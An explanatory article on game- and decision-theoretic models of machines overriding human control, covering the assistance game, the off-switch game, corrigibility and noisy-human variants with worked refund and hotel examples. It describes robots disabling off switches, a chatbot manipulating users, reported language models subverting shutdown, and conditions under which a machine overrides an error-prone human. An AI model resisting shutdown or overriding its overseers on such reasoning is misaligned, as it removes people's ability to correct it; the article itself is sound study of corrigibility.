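# Models of human-machine interaction in which the machine can override human control

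## Background: an order, a machine and the option to override

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built small mathematical models of machines that can override human control. In each model a person gives an order or holds an off switch, and the machine complies, waits for her decision or acts against it. Most of the models come from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. Researchers use the models to find when a capable machine best serves its own goals by leaving the person in control.

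Suppose an online shop puts a software assistant in charge of refunds. A customer writes that a ten-euro item arrived broken, and the assistant is about to pay. An employee watches the queue and can press a button that stops the assistant. But the assistant has full access to the shop's systems, so it could pay before she reacts, or disable the button first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar refund decision as its worked example. In that example, the shop can pay at once, refuse, or ask for the item back at a shipping cost of two euros, and the best choice depends partly on whether the customer is telling the truth.

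The assistant *overrides* the employee when it acts against her order, or acts without giving her a chance to stop it. It *waits*, or defers, when it announces the payment and lets her approve it or switch the assistant off.

### Utility, belief and the assistance game

A *utility* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose that, for the employee, paying an honest claim is worth 10, paying a false one is worth −10, and paying nothing is worth 0. The assistant doesn't know whether the claim is honest, but it has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the things it does not know. If it assigns an 80% probability to the claim being honest, the *expected utility* of paying is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. This is higher than the 0 for paying nothing, so an assistant that maximises the employee's expected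 utility will pay the claim if these are its only two options.

In a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual reason for assuming that an agent maximises something (transcript in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by her own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The theorem puts almost no limit on what that function is about, so it applies to agents with harmful goals as well as helpful ones.

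A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to everything a player may have observed so far, such as "pay claims under twenty euros and ask about the rest". A *game* consists of players, the moves open to each, what each knows when moving, and the payoffs, which are the utilities the players get from each possible outcome. Many models of override assume a *common payoff*, which means that the human and the machine receive the same utility from every outcome, whereas poker players have opposed payoffs.

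With a common payoff, the two have no conflict of interest, only a difference in knowledge. This is the idea of the *assistance game*, in which human and machine share the human's utility but only the human knows what it is. The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of an agent's goals from its behaviour.) Their game runs like this:

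1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes what the human values. The human observes θ. The machine knows only the probabilities with which chance drew it.
2. Human and machine both look at the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the game returns to step 2.

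Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The machine aims to satisfy the human's wants rather than copy them. For example, a robot that watches someone on a weekday morning and infers that she wants coffee should try to get coffee for her, not for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toy example of how a common payoff affects behaviour. The human makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips as a sign that she prefers paperclips will make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is nearly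 indifferent and makes 50 of each, the total is 51. The shared reward therefore gives her a reason to give up 0.04 at the start to inform the robot, without any separate reward for teaching.

It also depends on the robot interpreting the signal correctly. The best pair of policies assumes that the human and robot coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, which real users and machines have not done. Computing that pair is hard in general, but the game's structure makes it easier because the robot's policy needs only the current state and its belief about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation required by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

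Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2016 definition, condensed the approach into three principles, which Benavoli and colleagues restate. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In lecture slides, Russell says he expects a machine that solves an assistance game optimally to defer to the human, ask permission and allow people to switch it off.

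The first principle rests on a large engineering assumption. Economists have long studied employers who must set incentives for employees with desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that AI differs because the misalignment comes entirely from missing information: if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. The assistance game therefore assumes that designers can give a machine the goal "whatever this person values" and ensure that it keeps that goal, but the game's definition doesn't explain how.

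### Obeying, waiting, allowing shutdown and serving interests

Obeying an order, waiting for approval, allowing shutdown and serving a person's interests are four kinds of good behaviour that are easy to confuse. They often occur together, but for any two of them, a machine can do one without doing the other.

If the employee types "refund this customer now" and the assistant pays within a second, it has obeyed without waiting. Another assistant might follow every instruction about refunds but start a second copy of itself that keeps running after she presses the button. It obeys her orders about the work but does not allow shutdown. An assistant that pays small claims without asking anyone, while the button works all day, allows shutdown but does not wait for approval. If a thief starts emptying the shop's account at three in the morning and the assistant doesn't freeze the account until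 the sleeping employee approves, it has waited, against her interests.

The remaining two pairs are easiest to see with a chatbot. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a highly competent one trained by its developers to maximise the time a user spends talking to it, which benefits some users but not others. Such a chatbot could allow shutdown without serving the user's interests, by leaving the stop command working but shaping the conversation so that she never wants to give it, even when she would be better off leaving. Carey and Everitt also describe a stranger policy, in which the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. Because it still works out what she values, it shuts down whenever it ought to, so it serves her interests, at least with regard to shutdown, while disobeying her.

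Carey and Everitt call a system *obedient* to a shutdown order if it would shut down with probability 1 if the human asked it to, even in cases where she never actually asks. Without those cases, a chatbot could count as obedient by talking the user out of every request before she made it.

Obedience in this sense guarantees very little by itself, because the human may fail to request shutdown when she should. A second condition, *vigilance*, requires her to request shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the machine continue has a lower expected utility for her than shutting it down. But a machine can make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would do serious damage and a vigilant human has no reason to ask. A third condition, *caution*, closes this loophole by requiring that shutting the machine down leave the human, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral level of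 0.

Together, the three conditions imply that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the machine to stop and the obedient machine does, so she gets the value of stopping. In all other cases she does at least as well as that. Her expected utility is therefore at least the value of shutdown, which is 0 or more by the caution condition.

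The guarantee depends mostly on vigilance, which is a property of a particular human and a particular machine together, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the machine alone. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Carey and Everitt point out that a machine could cure cancer, manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and still satisfy all three conditions, because the good outweighs the harm.

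### From Turing's power switch to the off-switch game

In his 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing said that the human species should feel greatly humbled even if it could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not consider whether a machine might resist being turned off. He did remark that people who give a machine its orders need not know what the consequences will be, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want.

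Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. If the robot's utility function counts games of chess, any action that ends in shutdown has very low utility, because a robot that is off plays no more games. If the robot can foresee the shutdown and do something about it, the action with the highest expected utility is to prevent it. The robot would resist even without an instinct for survival, because staying on is a means to playing chess. Staying on would equally be a means to almost any other goal that the robot could pursue better while running.

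One objection to this argument is that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs a self-preservation incentive into it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this view with Omohundro's. The objection fails because the argument never assumes such an incentive. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, makes a better objection. The essay argues that a chess program searches only among chess positions and that its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power will not lead it to consider breaking into another computer.

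That argument seems right about an ordinary chess program, but it is much weaker for a system that can issue commands to the computer it runs on. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several large language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In the formal models, the modeller assumes the option exists by putting "disable the switch" on the machine's list of moves, and then works out when that move is the best one.

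The best-known form of the argument is Russell's "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His slides set it out as a syllogism: the robot's task is to bring the coffee; a robot that is off brings nothing; so the robot must disable its off switch. A designer can most easily change the first premise. A machine that treats fetching coffee as a fixed goal reaches the conclusion directly. If its goal is instead for the person to have what she wants, and it is unsure whether that is coffee, then her reaching for the switch is evidence about what she wants.

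*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named the property that designers wanted. Under its definition, a *corrigible* system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The paper also proposed a smaller problem as a first test. This *shutdown problem* is to design a machine that shuts down when told to, neither prevents its programmers from giving that instruction nor causes them to give it, and is otherwise useful. None of the utility functions examined in the paper met all of its requirements.

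Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Their deliberately crude example is a machine whose makers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The machine is uncertain about the details, but its makers gave it the wrong instructions for resolving that uncertainty.

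A year later the Berkeley group tried making the machine uncertain about the human's utility anyway, first in the assistance game and then in a much smaller one, the *off-switch game*. In the off-switch game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for a human who may switch it off. The group found that the uncertain machine has a positive reason to wait if the human is rational. Benavoli and colleagues have since rebuilt the game so that the human moves first, by reporting which options she prefers. The machine estimates her utility from those reports, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing.

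These models differ in the order of moves, in who knows what, and in the payoff the machine pursues. The model of Soares and colleagues, for example, does not include what the programmers truly want.

| Model | Who moves first | Who knows what | Whose payoff the machine pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown button (Soares and colleagues) | The machine acts, the programmers press the button or not, the machine acts again | The machine knows how likely each of its actions makes a press, and sees whether one occurs | A function written by the programmers: their possibly flawed first attempt at their goals if nobody presses, a reward for shutting down if somebody does |
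| Assistance game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Both act at every step | The human knows her own values; the machine has a belief about them | The human's |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The machine | The human knows what the action is worth to her; the machine has a belief about it | The human's |
| Causal shutdown model (Carey and Everitt) | The machine acts, the human requests shutdown or not, the machine decides whether to comply | Varies with the case | Left open; the human's utility serves to grade the machine's behaviour |
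| Signalling version of the assistance game (Benavoli and colleagues) | The human, by reporting preferences | The human knows her utility; the machine estimates it from her reports | The human's |

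## Why an uncertain machine waits for a rational human

The off-switch game has one human, one machine and one possible action, such as paying a refund. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant it to work like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a small abstract game that stands in for many messier situations. Write U for what the action is worth to the human. She knows U, while the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first, and it can act at once (for instance by disabling her switch), wait for her decision or switch itself off. The payoffs, which both players share, look like this when an outcome with the machine off counts as 0:

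| Machine's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the action proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice changes the payoff only if the machine waits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the same game with an extra opening move, a random draw of U that the human sees but the machine does not. The paper also points out that the game doesn't require a physical switch, so it fits any situation in which a machine can hand a decision to a person.

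Suppose the refund assistant assigns probability 0.7 to a payment being worth +4 and probability 0.3 to its being worth −6. Acting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0, and switching itself off yields 0. If the assistant waits, a rational employee lets the payment through when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative, which here is acting, so Δ = 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8.

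### The proof

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of worth U proceed. A machine that waits gets U with that probability and 0 otherwise, so

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the machine's belief. A rational human lets the action proceed if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. In symbols, π(U) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and π(U)U is therefore equal to max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

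For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average, E[max(U, 0)], is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0. So waiting is at least as good as either acting or switching off, and Δ cannot be negative. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in the off-switch paper.

The second half says when Δ is strictly positive. Compare waiting with each alternative separately:

- Waiting beats acting by Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the probability that the action is harmful times the average size of the harm.
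- Waiting beats switching off by Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the probability that the action is beneficial times the average benefit.

Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive, so Δ is positive and waiting is the only optimal move. In the refund example, the amounts are 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Δ is again 1.8.

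Only the belief's chances of benefit and harm and the average size of each matter here, so the +4 and −6 could be averages over hundreds of possible good and bad refunds of differing value. The graphs in the original paper are for beliefs shaped like a bell curve, but Wängberg and colleagues use a similar reduction to calculate the machine's best move for a belief of any shape.

The theorem also holds for a machine that is nearly sure of itself, though Δ may then be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of a software assistant, Rob, that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility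 of 18 and Δ is 8. Neth then changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking outright now has an expected utility of 40 and asking has one of 40.5, so Rob still asks, but Δ is only 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve. Δ grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero. It is about 0.4 standard deviations when the centre is at zero, but only about 0.08 when the centre is one standard deviation away. Δ falls to 0 as the machine approaches certainty, at which point asking a rational human neither helps nor hurts it. They also prove that, for a machine already certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, so the possibility of her making a mistake is enough to make the machine override her or shut itself down.

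### Asking as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to a theorem about the value of information. Roughly, a decision maker never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the result to L. J. Savage and I. J. Good, and Neth lists a similar proof by Hosiasson from 1931. In symbols, if an observation can have several results e, and the decision maker chooses among options f, then

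Σ p(e) · max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f].

On the left, she picks the best option for each result, and the sum averages over the results. On the right, she picks one option and keeps it whatever the result is.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total net income, and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme can't do worse, because it does at least as well as the uniform one in every state. The states correspond to the possible results of the observation in the theorem.

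The employee's answer is an observation with two possible results. If she approves, the best option is to pay, which is worth 4. If she presses the switch, the best option is not to pay, which is worth 0. The expected value with her answer is 2.8, compared with 1.0 for the best choice without it.

Good's theorem applies only when looking is "free". Ahmed and Salow stress that this excludes every kind of loss, including lost time and missed opportunities, and that looking must not affect the events that determine whether the options succeed. The decision maker must also maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by *conditionalisation*, which means that when she learns something, she adopts the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that she would learn it. Neth adds that she must be certain in advance that she will update this way, and he doubts that real machines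 would meet these conditions.

The analogy with the off-switch game is close but not perfect, because someone who has looked at the evidence is still free to choose, while a machine that waits has bound itself to the human's answer. As Neth points out, this makes no difference in the original game, because after hearing a rational human's answer the machine would make the same choice. It does make a difference once her answer might be wrong, since the machine might then choose differently if it were free to.

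With a rational human, the game gives a stronger result than Good's theorem. The theorem guarantees an improvement only on average, and free evidence may mislead in a particular case. Because the rational employee's answer never misleads, waiting yields max(U, 0) every time, and the machine could not have done better even if it had known U from the start. The proof therefore works for any belief, including a badly mistaken one.

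### Why lightning is different

A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to wait only if it can learn more about that objective. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing step by step when chance affects the results, an agent that is unsure of its rewards can replace the possible reward functions with their average without changing its behavior. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this is invalid if further evidence about the true objective may still arrive. If the refund assistant has nobody to ask, it should treat the payment as worth its average value, 1.0, and go ahead. It waits only because the employee can tell whether the payment is good or bad.

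The value of waiting depends on the rational employee's judgement. If she were replaced by lightning that knocked out the machine 30% of the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, less than the 1.0 from acting, so Δ would be −0.3. The employee also stops the payment 30% of the time, but she does so exactly when it is harmful, and this accounts for the whole difference between 2.8 and 0.7.

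More generally, if the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p that doesn't depend on U, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting can at best tie with the better of the two. It does so, for example, when p is 1 and the shutdown never happens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare these ties to the result of Soares and colleagues, whose methods could at most make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A machine that pursues the human's utility would have good reason to prevent random shutdowns, for example by installing a lightning rod, and still leave her switch alone.

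A machine with a fixed goal has no such reason to treat the employee's decision differently from a lightning strike. Suppose the designers give the assistant 1 point for every refund it pays. The employee's decision then carries no information about how many points a refund earns. Acting earns 1 point for certain and waiting earns 0.7 on average, so the assistant acts. The coffee robot disables its off switch for the same reason.

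### The premises

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, puts the argument informally: the machine benefits from being switched off, because the human will press the switch to prevent something contrary to her values. Written out in full, the case for leaving people in control rests on seven premises:

1. The machine pursues the human's utility.
2. It is unsure what that utility is, and its belief about it is sound.
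3. The human chooses well.
4. She knows what matters to the choice.
5. Asking her is free.
6. There is one decision and one machine.
7. Her use of the switch is the machine's only source of information about her utility.

If all seven conditions hold, the machine does at least as well by waiting for the human as by overriding her, and strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

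The argument can't start without premise 1, as the assistant with its points for refunds illustrates. Given premises 3 to 5, Theorem 1 holds for every belief, sound or not. The worst that a mistaken belief can do in the basic game is to rule out harm altogether, which brings Δ down to 0 and leaves the machine indifferent. Premise 2's demand for a sound belief matters if the human sometimes errs. The machine then has to weigh her likely answer against its own opinion, and a mistake in that opinion can lead it to override her when it shouldn't. Russell expects that the machine may never become completely certain of human values. That would keep Δ above zero for a rational human, but with no guaranteed minimum.

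Premise 4 is easy to miss because U combines values and facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a machine with perfect knowledge of the human's utility function could need an off switch, because it could lack some fact that she has and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The assistant may know exactly what the shop's attitude to false claims is but not have seen the email in which the customer withdrew this one. In their game, only the machine can be ignorant in this way, because the human always knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the human lacks information that the machine has, the machine may avoid shutdown even if she is perfectly rational.

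On premise 5, a machine will ask as long as the loss from asking is below Δ. The refund assistant would accept a loss of up to 1.8. Rob, when he is 90% sure about the hotel, would accept only 0.5, and interrupting a busy employee might easily cause a larger loss than that. On premise 6, the paper suggests that the two players could represent, at the extreme, the whole human race and all its AI systems. It leaves sequences of decisions, longer lists of possible actions and a second human to later work.

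### Learning without the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the objection to premise 7 in their own conclusion, where they call it an important limitation that the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information about the objective. If the machine has other sources, it might disable its switch, use them to learn what it needs, and then decide for itself whether to act.

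To see how serious this is in the refund example, suppose the assistant has a fourth option: disable the button, look through the customer's past orders, and then pay or refuse. If the records always reveal whether the payment is good, this option is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, the same as waiting. If the records are right only 90% of the time, for good and bad payments alike, the assistant does best to follow them, and the option is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 = 2.34. As long as the other six premises hold, disabling the switch is never strictly better than waiting, because the human's answer is always right and waiting for it does not reduce the payoff.

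But if asking the employee lowers the payoff by even 0.1, the tie at 2.8 is broken, and an assistant with perfect records does better to disable the button. With the less reliable records, it does better to disable the button once the loss exceeds 0.46. Mistakes by the employee have a similar effect. If she gives the wrong answer one time in five, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.88, which is less than the 2.34 from records that are right nine times in ten. The objection therefore becomes serious if premise 3 or premise 5 also fails, and hardly anyone would claim that real people never make mistakes and that their time has no value.

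Information from other sources also weakens the machine's incentive to wait, even if it leaves the switch alone. Suppose the assistant reads the nine-in-ten records first and they support paying. Its probability that the payment is good rises from 0.7 to about 0.95, and Δ falls from 1.8 to about 0.27. With enough evidence of this kind, Δ approaches zero. LessWrong's entry on fully updated deference describes this as the central difficulty for schemes based on uncertainty, because a machine that has learned its target by observing people has no further reason to defer to them.

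Even if disabling the button and waiting for the employee had exactly equal payoffs, the employee would be unprotected, because the payoffs count only what happens with the refund. An assistant that disables the button and then makes the right decision scores the same as one that waits for the employee to make it. If she values being able to stop the machine, or needs that ability for the next decision, the payoffs have to include its value separately.

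## When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limits of their own theorem with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. There is little doubt that the car should drive safely to school, and if something is wrong with the driving, the child will hardly understand the problem, let alone respond well. This argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

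The theorem relies on premise 3, that the human chooses well, but nobody always does. If the machine waits for the human's decision, she may stop a good action or let a harmful one through.

Whether the machine should accept that cost depends on what it would conclude from her answer. Suppose it would act if left to itself, because E[U] is positive. Waiting then makes a difference only when she presses the switch, and in that case the machine gives up U. So

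Δ = −Pr(press) × E[U | press],

where E[U | press] is the average worth of the action in the cases where she presses. Δ is positive only if this average is negative, so the machine strictly prefers to wait only if a press would convince it that the action is harmful. By the same reasoning, a machine that would otherwise switch itself off waits only if her approval would convince it that the action is good.

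This holds for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and it makes the switch weaker than it looks. The machine must obey a press, but it leaves the switch working only when it expects to agree with the press. It would act the same way if the human could only give advice.

### Mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with a *noisily rational* human. She lets an action worth U proceed with probability

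π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

This logistic curve is close to 0 for very harmful actions, one half at U = 0, and close to 1 for very good ones. The error parameter β has the same units as U and sets how gradually the curve rises. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and at a very large β she chooses almost at random. With β = 2, she chooses wrongly 38% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 12% of the time when 4 are, and 0.7% of the time when 10 are.

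Waiting for the employee's decision can be better for the refund assistant even when the employee makes many mistakes. With a refund worth +4 or −6, waiting is better than paying at once as long as β is below about 10.8. At that value, the employee approves 59% of good refunds and stops 64% of harmful ones, which is only a little better than guessing.

For a general formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for such distributions says that E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for a smooth function f with slope f′. Putting π in place of f and subtracting the value of the better alternative to waiting gives

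Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

The human corrects the machine when she reverses its best guess. She does this by pressing the switch if μ is positive and by letting the action proceed if μ is negative.

The first term is the gain that arises because the human's corrections depend on U. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if she made corrections just as often but at random. The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to approve an action when it gets slightly better. If that slope is negative on average, so that she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the machine never waits.

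For a normal belief, σ²E[π′] is the covariance between U and π(U), which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The formula holds for a belief of any shape if it is written with the covariance. In the refund example with a perfectly rational employee, the covariance is 2.1 and the loss from random corrections is 0.3, so Δ is 1.8, as before.

It is hard to see from this formula when Δ is positive, since both terms depend on μ, σ and β together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, needed an answer for one machine before they could study groups of machines. They proved that, with a normal belief and a noisily rational human, the machine waits if and only if

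|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Their proof goes as follows for a positive μ:

1. The alternative to waiting is acting, so Δ = E[π(U)U] − E[U] = −E[U / (1 + e^(U/β))].
2. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−U/2β) turns this into Δ = −E[e^(−U/2β) W(U)], where W(U) = U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). The values of W at U and −U are equal in size and opposite in sign.
3. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/2β) produces another bell curve of the same width, scaled by a positive constant, with its centre moved from μ to μ − σ²/(2β).
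4. Δ therefore has the opposite sign to the average of W over the shifted curve. This average is zero if the shifted curve is centred on zero, positive if its centre is to the right of zero, and negative if it is to the left. So Δ is zero or more if and only if μ is at most σ²/(2β).

A negative μ gives the mirror image, because this human is as likely to err about an action worth −3 as about one worth +3.

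Suppose μ = 1. If σ = 2, the machine waits for any human with β up to 2. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is about 0.40 for a perfectly rational human, 0.21 at β = 1, zero at β = 2 and −0.21 at β = 4. If σ = 1, the machine waits only up to β = 0.5, so halving its uncertainty cuts the maximum β it tolerates to a quarter. A human with β = 0.5 misjudges an action worth 1 only 12% of the time, but the machine will not wait for anyone less reliable.

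The assistant's belief about the refund has only two possible values, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 21. A normal belief with the same mean and variance would give a threshold of β = 10.5, close to the exact 10.8.

As σ shrinks to zero, so does the threshold, which agrees with the earlier result that a machine certain of U waits only for a rational human. When the machine is certain of U, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive and Δ = Uπ(U) if U is negative. (The 2016 paper swaps these two expressions.) Neither can be above zero, and each is zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. An assistant that is certain a refund is worth +4 learns nothing from an employee's decision, and it loses 0.04 on average by waiting for her if she wrongly stops one such refund in a hundred, so it pays without her.

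The car with the toddler is close to this extreme, with a small σ and an enormous β. It also shows a weakness of the logistic curve, which makes mistakes rare when the stakes are high. The stakes are high in a moving car, so the model can represent the child only with a β so large that even quite important choices are nearly coin tosses. No value of β fits someone who handles everyday choices well but misjudges a few high-stakes ones.

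If every value in the game becomes ten times larger, μ and σ both grow tenfold, and so does the largest β at which the machine still waits. The model therefore implies, reassuringly, that people keep more control when more is at stake. This assumes that β grows more slowly than the stakes, which only data on how people choose can support.

The β in the formula is also the machine's estimate of how well the human makes decisions, and this estimate may understate her competence. The rule that denies the toddler control of the switch would then let the machine override a competent adult.

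Since a larger σ² makes the inequality easier to satisfy, a designer could make a machine defer to people who make more mistakes by making it less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the machine first gets a noisy reading of a customer's preference. The average payoff was highest when the machine was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty raised the machine's incentive to defer (Δ) but lowered the payoff. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, which suggests that it will be harder to secure oversight this way for machines that make complicated decisions.

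### A human who is right with some probability

Wängberg and colleagues model a human who picks the better option with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p, without using the bell curve or the logistic curve.

Game theory normally assumes that players are rational, and this human isn't, so Wängberg and colleagues model her as a rational player who has a utility function u with probability p and its exact opposite, −u, with probability 1 − p. She maximises whichever she has. Because she has only two options, the worse one by u is the better one by −u, so she behaves just as before. The machine always pursues u but doesn't know which function she has. Their payoffs are the same when she has u and opposed when she has −u.

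In the refund example, an assistant that waits for an employee who is right with probability p faces four cases:

| Refund | Employee's choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Approves (right) | 0.7p | 4 |
| Good | Stops it (wrong) | 0.7(1 − p) | 0 |
| Harmful | Stops it (right) | 0.3p | 0 |
| Harmful | Approves (wrong) | 0.3(1 − p) | −6 |

Waiting is therefore worth 2.8p − 1.8(1 − p) = 4.6p − 1.8. Paying at once is worth 1.0, so waiting is better if p is above 2.8/4.6, or about 0.61. The assistant overrides any employee who is right less than about 61% of the time.

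In general, let G be the probability of benefit times its average size (here 2.8), and L the probability of harm times its average size (here 1.8). The machine waits if p is at least max(G, L)/(G + L). This threshold is never below one half and approaches 1 as the machine becomes sure that the action is good or sure that it is bad.

When the booking's value lies between −40 and 60, Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, books without asking Alice unless she is right about her own wishes at least 69% of the time. This threshold rises to 98.8% when Rob is 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Unlike with the logistic curve, the size of the stakes does not affect the threshold. If every refund were worth ten times as much, the employee would still need to be right 61% of the time.

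People may also be better at recognising good actions than harmful ones, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that the human approves a good action and b the probability that she stops a harmful one. Waiting is then worth

aG − (1 − b)L.

It beats acting if bL is greater than (1 − a)G, which means that the harm she prevents outweighs the benefit she blocks. It beats switching off if aG is greater than (1 − b)L. (The main theorem of the 2017 paper prints b where 1 − b belongs, although its proof has the correct version, and the corollary that compares acting with waiting leaves out a term.)

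When error rates are unequal, overall accuracy is a poor guide to the value of waiting for the human. An employee who approves every refund is right 70% of the time, since 70% of refunds are good, but waiting for her is worth 1.0, the same as not asking. Another employee, who approves only 60% of good refunds but stops 90% of harmful ones, is right 69% of the time, yet waiting for her is worth 1.5.

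The calculation uses five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit, the average harm, a and b. Multiplying a by the average benefit is correct only if the human is as accurate about small benefits as about large ones, so Wängberg and colleagues claim too much when they say that these numbers are enough for any belief and any pattern of mistakes.

Suppose good refunds are worth either 1 or 7, equally often, and the employee approves all the large ones and stops all the small ones. Then a is 0.5 and the average benefit is 4, so the formula counts 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.4 for the good refunds she approves, but they actually contribute 0.7 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.45. A noisily rational human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the five numbers understate the value of waiting for her.

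### Learning from imperfect choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, make two criticisms of this model. They find it counterintuitive to describe a person who errs as someone who minimises her utility. That seems minor, because the function −u is only a bookkeeping device, and the payoffs would be the same if the employee tossed a weighted coin. The more serious criticism is that the machine in the model never learns what the human wants from anything she does, although learning from human behaviour is one of Russell's three principles for assistance games.

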